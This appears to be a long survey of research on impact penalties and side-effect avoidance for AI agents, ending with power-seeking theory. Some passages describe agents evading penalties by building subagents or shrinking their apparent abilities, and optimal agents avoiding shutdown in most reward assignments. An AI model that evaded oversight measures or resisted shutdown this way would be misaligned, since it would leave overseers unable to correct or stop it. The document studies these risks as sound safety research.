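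Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The assumption about Alice also means that if her test room had contained a vase and her reward had led the robot to break it, the method would count this as evidence that she did not mind. It therefore protects unfamiliar things better than familiar things that the designer overlooked.

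### The state of the room as evidence

Shah and colleagues used the room itself as evidence. If people have been walking around a vase for some time and it is still whole, they have probably taken care not to break it. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts from the single state $s_0$ in which the robot begins work. It considers every history that could have led there and looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make $s_0$ most likely:

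$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \ln \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then adds the inferred reward to the stated one, with a weight that the designer has to choose.

In an invented example, someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each time they walk across the room, so its chance of surviving 20 walks is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A careful person almost never breaks it, so the vase is about eight times as likely to be intact if the person is careful. But if nobody's route passes the vase, it survives either way, and its condition is no evidence of whether they care about it.

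Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability and with a simple penalty for any change in the room's features:

| Test | Simple penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train that the robot can break | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | fails | fails | passes |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions this | only if weak | only if weak | passes |
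| Train needs a battery, reward omits this | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase that the person never passed | passes | passes | fails |

The battery tests show RLSP's advantage over an impact penalty. Relative reachability discourages using up a battery because doing so is irreversible. RLSP starts from a room where one battery is gone and the train is running, and infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because that explanation fits the evidence about equally well.

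In the last test, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the person's starting position, from which no sensible route went near the vase. When they withheld that position, the algorithm evaluated more possible histories, some of them passing the vase, and the robot left the vase intact.

RLSP must also be given a model of how the world works, the features that matter and the length of time people have been acting. Overestimating that time did little harm to what it learned about things to avoid, but made it undervalue the apples, since a person who picked only two in 100 steps would seem not to want them much. Shah and colleagues added that the algorithm would miss conditions that people value but did not create, such as oxygen in the air. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up, replaced the given model with learned ones and tested the idea on simulated robots. Its method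 learned to perform tasks fairly well from a few observed states, but it did not aim to avoid side effects.

### Asking people

An agent can also ask the user what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divided the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the agent treats the uncertain features as forbidden and finds the best policy that doesn't change them.

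To avoid tedious questions, the agent first works out which features matter. A door, for example, is worth asking about only if the best policy would open it under some set of answers. If the agent may ask about only a few features, it chooses the questions with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps, a route across a carpet takes 8, a route that involves moving a box takes 12, and the agent has one question. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may only move the box. It then takes the safe route, which is 8 steps longer than the route it would have taken had it asked about the box. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that it may only cross the carpet, and the safe route is then 12 steps longer than the one it missed. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

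In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets each, the algorithm matched exhaustive search wherever the two could be compared, and took much less time. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was greatest when many features mattered and the agent could ask about only some of them. A sequel by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers agents that start without a safe policy. Such an agent asks questions until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

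The guarantee depends on a complete model of the world. If no feature represents the vase, the agent cannot ask about the vase or detect that it is breaking it.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, assumed that designers would miss some side effects and had the agent learn about them after deployment. The agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again with the task as its first objective and reducing side effects as its second. It reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, which they called the slack, $\delta$.

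Their longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), gives a way to calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects entirely:

$$\delta = \left| V^*(s_0) - \hat{V}^*(s_0) \right|$$

Here $V^*$ is the best value the agent can achieve on its task, and $\hat{V}^*$ is the best it can achieve without any of the actions known to cause side effects. If pushing a box across a rug takes 20 steps and going around takes 26, the slack must be at least 6 for the agent to avoid the rug. A user who will not wait that long has to accept some dirt on the rug. The slack is easier to choose than the weight of an impact penalty because it is in the same units as the task.

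The kind of feedback affected what the agent learned. In simulated box-pushing and driving, correcting the agent as it worked required the fewest samples. Full demonstrations did not always help, because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. If people objected only to severe effects, the agent never learned about mild ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues restricted the feedback method to effects that appear immediately and are undesirable but not dangerous, since the agent may have to cause some before it learns to avoid them. They also suggested that people could instead change the environment, for example by rolling up the rug, which can prevent even effects the agent cannot avoid.

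### Keeping later tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues gave a different reason for leaving things intact, which is that the agent may have to do another task in the same place. A broken vase cannot hold flowers. The method needs no evidence about people, only a distribution $F$ over possible future tasks. In the experiments, each task was to reach one particular state, and all states were equally likely. The agent's extra reward is

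$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to the goal of task $i$ and $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

By itself, this reward encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose the world moves from state 0 to state 1 by default and cannot return. Staying in state 0 keeps both future tasks possible (reaching state 0 and reaching state 1), so the agent gains by blocking the change whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it blocks the change unless the task of reaching state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching state 0.

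To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduced an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then head for the goal of the future task, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have arrived. If they need $n$ and $n'$ steps in a world without chance, the value is

$$V_i(s, s') = \gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \min\left(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

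If a person eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires it. The extra reward for that task is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in worlds without chance, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does. The method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability in such worlds, so its main contribution was to derive that penalty from a simple account of why side effects matter. They ran the baseline from the start of the episode because they had come to doubt the stepwise version.

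In the tests, the exact method avoided interference and every side effect, including in a puzzle where the agent had to collect two coins without getting two boxes stuck. A reward for being able to return to the starting state failed there, because collecting a coin makes it impossible to return. With three boxes and coins, the exact method ran out of memory. A version using a neural network left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

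### Other people's abilities

The future-task reward, like AUP, considers only what the agent itself could do later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead considered whoever acts after it. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an additional

$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where each $V$ is a possible value function for the others and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient".

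In one experiment, two agents each need the only key to a factory. The first agent loses 1 point if it returns the key, and the second loses 90 if the first keeps it. The two work at the same time, so the first agent receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the second's reward as they work. It returns the key if $90\alpha_2 > 1$, which means $\alpha_2$ only has to be just above 0.011. If $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which loses the first agent 8 points and gains the second 8.

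A large coefficient can itself cause side effects. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about itself builds a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. One variant of the reward gives no credit for improving on the initial state, so it discourages harm without rewarding help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to obtain realistic value functions, and their results come from gridworlds. They also noted that an agent may avoid finishing its task to postpone the penalty for harm it has done.

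### Learning what can be undone

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise without a person having to put everything back after each attempt. They trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to restore the starting conditions. The reset policy has its own reward and its own Q-values, and the robot may take action $a$ only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a) > Q_{\min}$$

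Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If a successful reset earns 1 point and a failed one earns nothing, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is roughly the probability that the robot can undo its next action. Later checks on software agents' tool calls used a similar idea.

In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward because it spent less time at the bottom.

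The robot can learn to avoid a danger only after encountering it or something similar. Eysenbach and colleagues also treated all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The veto assumes that the robot can complete its task and still return to the start, so a strict veto would rule out any task that requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

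*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) did without the reset policy and estimated reversibility from the order of past observations. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which used the method for comparison, describes a classifier that learns whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. The training labels come from the agent's own records, so nobody has to supply them. The order of observations suggests that closing a door is reversible, because an open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, and that breaking a vase is not, because the whole vase always comes before its fragments.

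This works only if the agent's experience includes the reversals. If it often closes a door but never opens one, closing a door will look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the classifier compares observations only within a fixed time window, so it can miss changes that take longer to reverse. The method also uses a single threshold for blocking actions, which the designer has to adjust for each environment.

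Neither way of learning reversibility can distinguish an egg broken for an omelette from a broken vase. Telling them apart requires evidence about what people want, such as a designer's reward, the condition of a room or an answer to a question. With such evidence, an agent can use up a battery because someone wants the train to run, something relative reachability would discourage. But an agent that relies on this evidence has no safeguard where it is missing. RLSP's robot broke the vase that nobody had walked past, which was safe under relative reachability.

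## What impact penalties had not solved by 2021

An impact penalty can protect things even when the agent has no evidence of what people want, but in 2021 such penalties still had serious problems. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traced them to three choices the designer has to make: the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Other researchers doubted that good choices existed, or that they would help much.

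### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot harms nobody by standing still, so inaction is a reasonable baseline for it. For a car on the road, however, the stepwise inaction baseline includes a crash at every point of the journey. The plain inaction baseline, which starts at the beginning of the episode, seems to avoid this if the car starts out parked. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is then already moving when the episode starts.

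Krakovna and colleagues responded in their paper on future tasks that the baseline does not have to be safe, because it represents what happens by default. They argued that the agent should not lose reward for bad outcomes it did not cause.

This is reasonable as a rule about blame, but it fails to protect against some harms. The method rewards the agent for keeping a future task possible only if the reference agent, which does nothing, could also complete that task. If the reference agent's car crashes and injures the passenger, tasks that need an uninjured passenger no longer count, so the extra reward gives the real agent no reason to keep the passenger safe.

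A designer could replace inaction with a default policy that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues thought this would take a lot of time and not always be feasible. They considered safe baselines an open problem that researchers had to solve before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

Inaction also causes problems in rollouts, the simulations used to detect delayed damage. In AUP's rollouts, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. A robot that jumps over a gap therefore cannot prepare for its landing in the simulation, so the penalty counts a fall that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues suggested simulating the agent's actual policy after the action instead, but this might count some damage repeatedly. If the agent plans to break a vase in ten steps, every simulation until then will include the broken vase, while the simulation of doing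 nothing, used for comparison, will not.

### Closing the door

The stepwise baseline removed the incentive for offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But people sometimes want an agent to undo its own effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop and should close it again, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

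With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the new baseline includes a broken vase. Leaving the door open therefore incurs no further penalty, and closing it does not cancel the first one.

Suppose that a broken vase adds 5 points of penalty and that closing the door costs 1 point in lost time. These invented numbers give the following total costs:

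| Penalty | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | 5 | 6 |
| Stepwise baseline, all changes | 5 | 11 |
| Inaction since the start | at least 5 | 1 |

The second row applies to measures that also penalize gains, as AUP does. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, and these measures count that as a further change.

The plain inaction baseline gives the right result here, but it also makes the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. The rescue is the purpose of the task, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the plain baseline and using the task reward to make this distinction. The designer would reward every state in which the task is complete, for example by giving 1 point for each step in which the vase is whole. They acknowledged that designers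 can't list everything the agent should avoid in a task reward, but thought they could reasonably specify which effects belong to the task.

Lindner and colleagues found three drawbacks in this repair. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real damage. If the rescued vase adds 3 points of penalty at every step, the reward for keeping it whole must be more than 3 points per step. If the designer chooses 10 to be safe, the agent will accept up to 7 points of other damage per step to keep the vase.

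Another drawback is that many tasks have no completed state. An agent that runs a factory, for example, earns reward throughout the episode. The repair also gives the agent a new reason to resist being switched off, because the agent keeps earning reward after finishing its work.

Lindner and colleagues themselves suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be allowed to undo its effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. It would be allowed to close the door, because the open door does not follow from being at the shop, but not to put the vase back on the belt. Taylor and colleagues had proposed a similar distinction in 2016 for the AI that builds a house. The method needs a causal graph of the agent's surroundings and a task with a definite goal state, so Lindner and colleagues still considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

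### Chaotic surroundings

Small causes can have large effects in the real world. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, Turner asked other researchers for their objections to impact measures. One respondent observed that running a computer program releases heat, which moves air molecules and changes later weather. As a result, people do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. If the penalty counts all of this, every action has an enormous impact.

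Lindner and colleagues described the result as an incentive for inaction. With a large $\lambda$, the agent does nothing. If $\lambda$ is small enough to let the agent act, the penalty barely restrains it, because the penalty cannot distinguish a serious side effect from ordinary chaotic change. They thought the problem mattered most for actions that an agent needs in nearly every task, such as moving. If only rare actions such as firing a weapon have chaotic effects, a heavy penalty on them does little harm.

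Better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent with a very good model of the world incurs a penalty for its movements because it foresees that they will change the weather, which a cruder model would miss. Designers could limit the agent's ability to predict, but it needs that ability to avoid real side effects. They could also describe the world in less detail, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, but changes in the weather would show up even in a coarse description. An advanced system might also change its own description of the world to improve its predictions.

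A more promising remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30% whether or not the agent moves today, but moving completely changes whether it actually rains that day. A simulated future in which the agent moves and one in which it doesn't will then disagree about rain $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time, even though the probability of rain is the same in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein had compared probabilities in this way for the voter's breakfast, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete penalty that did so.

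The remedy depends on the agent being uncertain about the outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that the two probabilities stay closer together when the AI has difficulty predicting it. If the agent could forecast the rain accurately, each probability would be close to 0 or 1, and the difference between them would return.

Comparing probabilities can also permit interference. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who comes into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person on those occasions, and should leave the vase intact on the others. If the penalty compares only probabilities, the agent could keep the person out and break the vase itself 10% of the time without penalty, since the chance of a broken vase would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues therefore wanted to compare futures in which chance events turn out the same way, but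 admitted that it was unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

In her answer to Turner's question, Krakovna suggested measuring options instead of states. Every action may lead to a different future, but breaking a vase makes goals that involve vases harder to achieve in all of them. The SafeLife experiments of Turner and colleagues provide some support for this. On levels where yellow cells appeared randomly, AUP still worked, while a simple penalty for changed cells failed. AUP compares Q-values, which are averages over possible futures, so much of the random variation cancels out. But the AUP agent learned those averages from experience and could not forecast the game in detail, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a much better predictor.

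### Large effects and harmful effects

An impact penalty uses the size of a change as a proxy for harm, but a small change can do more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward in proportion to production and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste released. Some reactions release harmless substances such as oxygen and others release poisons, so a small release of poison can incur a smaller penalty than a large release of oxygen.

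Suppose an agent running a chemical plant can choose between two reactions that yield the same amount of product. One also produces 1 kilogram of toxic waste, and the other 5 kilograms of oxygen. The agent prefers the toxic reaction at every penalty weight $\lambda$ above zero, so adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't help. At a very high $\lambda$, the plant shuts down. The penalty also discourages beneficial changes. If the agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it would be penalized for doing so.

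A designer can correct this by giving the deviation measure information about values. Lindner and colleagues wrote both AUP and relative reachability in a common form:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, $V_x$ is the value of a state for goal $x$, $w_x$ is the weight of that goal, and $f$ turns the difference in value into a penalty. AUP gives all goals equal weight and uses the absolute value for $f$. A designer could instead include a goal that depends on clean water and give it a large weight. But the designer would need goals and weights that give sensible results in every situation, which is much like the original problem of writing a complete reward function.

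The results of AUP do not refute this objection, although they seem to. Five random goals were enough in a gridworld, and a single goal that nobody had chosen for its meaning worked in SafeLife. But in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, harmful actions such as wedging a crate in a corner or disabling the off switch also changed how well the agent could pursue other goals. No test offered a choice between a small poisonous change and a large harmless one. The SafeLife score counted only disturbed green cells and treated them all as equally valuable. The experiments therefore show that random goals can detect a change in the agent's options, but not that they can distinguish toxic waste from oxygen.

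In the real world, most random goals would also involve details such as the positions of air molecules. Krakovna noted that an agent unable to perceive such details would avoid this problem, but might also fail to detect poisonous gas in a room. A useful measure of impact probably has to draw on human values. She did not consider this a fatal flaw, because the measure only needs to be easier to design than a full account of what people want. She mentioned RLSP as a method that might already meet this standard.

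Turner replied in the same discussion that AUP measures how much an agent's abilities change, not how different the world looks. He asked readers to imagine choosing between two events. One rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach, and the other ruins the planet except for what the chooser needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum impact, because every state with the shell in its old position becomes unreachable. Attainable utility gives the ruined planet the higher impact, because the shell was useless to the chooser.

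The example shows an advantage of measuring goals, but the advantage depends on the goals. Rohin Shah, the RLSP paper's first author, thought relative reachability could get a similar benefit if the designer described the world by its relevant features. Krakovna came to a related conclusion after discussing it with Shah. If the description distinguishes blue vases from green ones, a random goal may assign them different values, in which case replacing one with the other counts as an impact. Both measures depend on the description unless the designer starts from the coarsest one that still captures everything people care about. Finding that description requires knowing a lot about what people value.

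### Setting the strength of the penalty

Even with a perfect measure of impact, the designer has to choose $\lambda$. Suppose a useful plan has reward $u_1$ and impact $d_1$, a catastrophic plan has a higher reward $u_2$ and a higher impact $d_2$, and doing nothing scores zero. The agent chooses the useful plan only if

$$\frac{u_2 - u_1}{d_2 - d_1} < \lambda < \frac{u_1}{d_1}$$

If the penalty weight is above this range, the agent does nothing, and if it is below, the catastrophic plan scores higher than the useful one. In the table's invented examples, the useful plan has a reward of 10 and an impact of 1.

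| Reward of catastrophe | Impact of catastrophe | Safe and useful $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 0.04 to 10 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 8 to 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | none |

A cautious designer might start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that this could skip the safe range, and Lindner and colleagues agreed. In the second row, a designer who starts at 12 and halves $\lambda$ goes from an agent that does nothing to one that causes the catastrophe.

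Turner argued that lowering $\lambda$ slowly would be safe if catastrophes had, for example, ten times the impact of reasonable plans. The first row shows why a large gap helps, but the gap must also be large compared with any error in the task reward. One respondent to Turner's question pointed out that if the stated goal greatly overvalues some option, the agent will accept a large impact to get it, even when that impact is measured correctly. This happens in the third row, where the catastrophe is the first plan the agent adopts as $\lambda$ falls. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task reward was meant to prevent this.

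In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight $\lambda$ gradually during training so that the agent could learn its task first. This is acceptable in a simulation, where early mistakes harm nobody. But an agent trained this way in the real world would face the weakest penalty at the start, when it had the least experience.

Lindner and colleagues recommended testing a penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. The designer of a trading system could run it on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such tests help only if the dangerous options appear in them. To avoid relying on $\lambda$ alone, they also suggested that the agent could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask its designer for feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with a large task reward. Later work on language-model agents tried adjusting the penalty's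 strength during use.

### Getting around the penalty

A capable agent might find a low-penalty plan that still does what the penalty was meant to prevent. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced AUP on LessWrong, quoted the requirement that an advanced agent have "no clever strategy" for evading the measure.

Krakovna saw a possible loophole in how penalties might treat chaotic effects. People usually hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. If designers exempted all other effects from the penalty, an agent that could predict much more than people can might deliberately use the exempt effects to cause large changes.

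Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examined how an agent could get around impact measures by building other agents. AUP is vulnerable to this because it measures only what the original agent can do. Suppose the agent could achieve a value of 10 on some auxiliary goal by itself and 50 with the help of a powerful second machine. Building the machine should add 40 to the penalty. But if the machine is programmed to hold the original agent's value at 10, the penalty is zero, and the machine can pursue the task by any means.

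Turner tried to close such loopholes by measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own task reward instead of separate auxiliary goals. An agent usually seeks power in order to do its own task better, so a penalty on that ability should be harder to evade. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could still make its ability appear smaller by restricting its own future actions. Measuring only the task reward also gives up some protection against ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase does not affect the agent's ability to do an unrelated task.

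Another respondent in *Best reasons for pessimism* expected each such repair to create a new loophole, because the agent still optimizes as hard as it can. The respondent preferred "mild optimization", in which the agent does not search for the best plan. In quantilization, for example, the agent chooses at random from the best few percent of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this does not reliably prevent side effects. If one in twenty of those actions breaks the vase, the agent will break it about one time in twenty. The respondent accepted that a mild optimizer might cause a catastrophe by negligence, but thought this was an easier problem than an agent that searches for loopholes.

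### Doubts about the whole approach

Turner had asked for objections because of a comment by Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research. Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment, and said other researchers agreed. He supported the grant anyway because he valued how Turner worked, and because some researchers he trusted were enthusiastic about the topic.

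Turner distinguished two grounds for such pessimism, that the problem might be too hard to solve and that a solution might not be very useful. As an example of the second, Turner worried that competition would encourage developers to weaken or remove a penalty that put them at a disadvantage, and that disaster could follow if even one developer did so with a powerful system.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quoted, doubted that low impact was the right goal. He expected people to need AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage a rapidly changing world. It is not clear what "low impact" would mean for such a system, or why bad outcomes would involve more impact than good ones. He thought the idea would make most sense if people could build AI that transformed the world, had decided not to, and were worried about building it by accident.

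Shah thought it would be hard for a measure to be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while still letting the AI do useful things. Another respondent suspected that AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophes. If so, an AI that relied on AUP for its safety would be unsuitable for ordinary work such as inventing a better product, because it could still cause a lot of lesser damage.

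In a comment on *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Turner accepted that low-impact AI could not do very ambitious things, at least for now. The post argues that some critics may be judging impact penalties as a complete solution to alignment, which nobody intended them to be. Turner continued the research mainly because it kept producing ideas that might later connect with other parts of alignment theory. One of the more sceptical respondents partly agreed, saying that relative reachability had shown how much a description of the world must reflect human values for a measure of change to be meaningful.

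## Why the work stalled as language models took over (2020–2024)

By the middle of 2022, the two researchers who had done most to develop impact penalties had stopped working on them. Krakovna's last paper proposing one was the 2020 study of future tasks. Turner finished his dissertation in 2022, then wrote a retrospective on his website, TurnTrout, in which he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He said he should have stopped working on impact measures "way earlier". In reply, Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and said she had moved on too.

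Shah had also turned to other problems. In 2022 he, Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Krakovna on the relative reachability paper, and others published a study of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct reward learns the wrong goal. In a well-known case, an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the far end learned to run to the far end, and it ran past the coin when researchers put it somewhere else.

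Some work on side effects continued. In 2022 Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli formalized the problem as one in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. They showed that the agent should then balance its provisional reward against its ability to do a range of later tasks, and tested this in two gridworlds. Saisubramanian and colleagues published their longer paper on learning from feedback the same year. At the University of Toronto, Toryn Klassen and colleagues, who had worked on considerate agents, went on to study side effects in planning and then "epistemic" side effects, which are unintended changes to what others know or believe. But the attempt to build a general impact penalty and make it work in larger and more realistic worlds stalled, and SafeLife was probably as far as it got before 2025.

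### A smaller place on the agenda

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made side effects one of their five research problems. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also co-wrote a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). That paper offered a "revised and expanded" collection of problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Side effects appear in the last of four subsections on alignment, in a paragraph of suggestions about unintended consequences.

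That paragraph still contains most of the older programme. It recommends more complex test environments, and agents that prefer easily reversible actions and leave things alone when their value is unclear. But where earlier work used the example of a robot and a vase, Hendrycks and colleagues describe platforms that maximized clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up addicting many of their users. The baselines and deviation measures from the gridworlds don't apply easily to that harm, because it affects people's habits and builds up over months.

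They said they had concentrated on unsolved problems and added new ones arising from recent progress, such as unexpected abilities in large pretrained models. Side effects were still unsolved, so giving them less space reflects a judgment about priorities, for which they gave no reason.

### The reasons Turner and Krakovna gave

Turner's retrospective is the fullest first-hand account of why someone left the field, and it is mostly about his own habits. In 2019 Filan advised him to draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner found the idea uncomfortable and kept to clearly bounded problems, where he could prove new theorems whether or not they mattered for alignment. He also worried about exposing himself to criticism.

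In early 2022 he became interested in a theory, proposed by Quintin Pope, about how people come to have their values. He gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment, which was enough to make him more hopeful. At the same time he lost confidence in several older approaches, including AUP. He noticed that he had no specific objection to the older approaches based on his new views, and suspected that he had never had much hope for them but had not wanted to admit it.

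The 2022 verdict was about AGI, so it is weak evidence against AUP as a way of preventing ordinary damage. Two years earlier, at the end of *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on TurnTrout, Turner had put 65% on the claim that some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for a very wide range of real-world tasks and for agents less capable than people. The 2022 verdict did not withdraw that estimate or report any experiment relevant to it.

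Turner had mentioned a more technical reason on AXRP in 2021. An impact penalty changes the reward used in training, but the trained system may not end up pursuing that reward. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and goal misgeneralization is an example of it. An agent trained to collect a coin can learn to run to the end of the level instead. Similarly, an agent trained with an impact penalty can learn to avoid the particular vases in its training rooms rather than damage in general.

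Krakovna's doubts about a value-free measure probably mattered too. On AXRP she described the original hope as "minimalistic value alignment", in which a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier to capture than human values and would still prevent catastrophes. Once an impact penalty needs information about human preferences, researchers have to weigh it against every other way of teaching a system what people want.

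Neither Krakovna nor TurnTrout gave language models as a reason for leaving. TurnTrout reproduces doubts that Oliver Habryka raised in 2019, including a worry that impact measures would draw attention away from more promising approaches. Krakovna's last paper on a penalty came out two years before ChatGPT. The rise of language models is therefore a weak explanation for why the founders left, but it may explain why so few people replaced them.

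### From attainable utility to power

The idea behind AUP carried over into the theory of power-seeking. Turner's explanation for why random goals worked was that many different goals depend on the agent's power, meaning its general ability to achieve goals. *Reframing Impact* proposed that misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. On this view, Turner explains, AUP amounts to adding "but don't gain power" to the agent's task.

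Turner, Shah and three colleagues made part of this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), which became a central part of Turner's dissertation. They defined the power of a state as the average value an agent can attain from it, over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

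Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that acts optimally for reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. AUP adds up changes in this kind of value across its auxiliary goals, while this formula averages the values themselves.

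A small example illustrates the main result. An agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or it can avoid this and choose among three others. It stays in whichever final state it reaches, and it discounts future rewards very little ($\gamma$ is close to 1). The rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The best policy is to accept the shutdown in the 6 cases where being off has the highest reward, and to avoid it in the other 18, or three-quarters.

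The same fraction holds for any four different rewards. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and a single one averages 1/2, so avoiding shutdown also leads to the state with more power.

The general theorem compares two actions. If the long-run options after one action include $n$ separate copies of the options after the other, then for any reward function, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states make the first action optimal. This fraction is half when $n = 1$ and three quarters in the example, where $n = 3$. A copy is a set of options that matches the other action's options once the states are relabelled, so the theorem applies only to environments with this symmetry. It also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, rewards that depend only on the state, an agent that acts optimally,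 and a discount factor close to 1.

A real system meets few of these conditions, and optimality is the most doubtful. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with the requirement only that changing a system's parameters can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In 2023 Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents by considering the goals consistent with an agent's behaviour in training.

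Counting reward functions also does not show which ones training will produce. Three-quarters of the assignments in the example favour avoiding shutdown, but developers do not pick an assignment at random, and they may train the system specifically to accept shutdown. The case for catastrophe requires that AI systems are likely to seek the kind of power that would disempower humanity. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that this family of theorems does not establish that claim.

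Turner came to regret the time he had spent on power-seeking as well as on impact measures. When Krakovna asked why, he said it seemed unlikely that people would one day say alignment would have gone unsolved without his work on power-seeking. Krakovna found that more plausible. She thought others might build on the theory to design systems without incentives to seek power, and she had been using the 2021 paper to explain the problem to colleagues at DeepMind.

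### Why impact penalties did not fit language models

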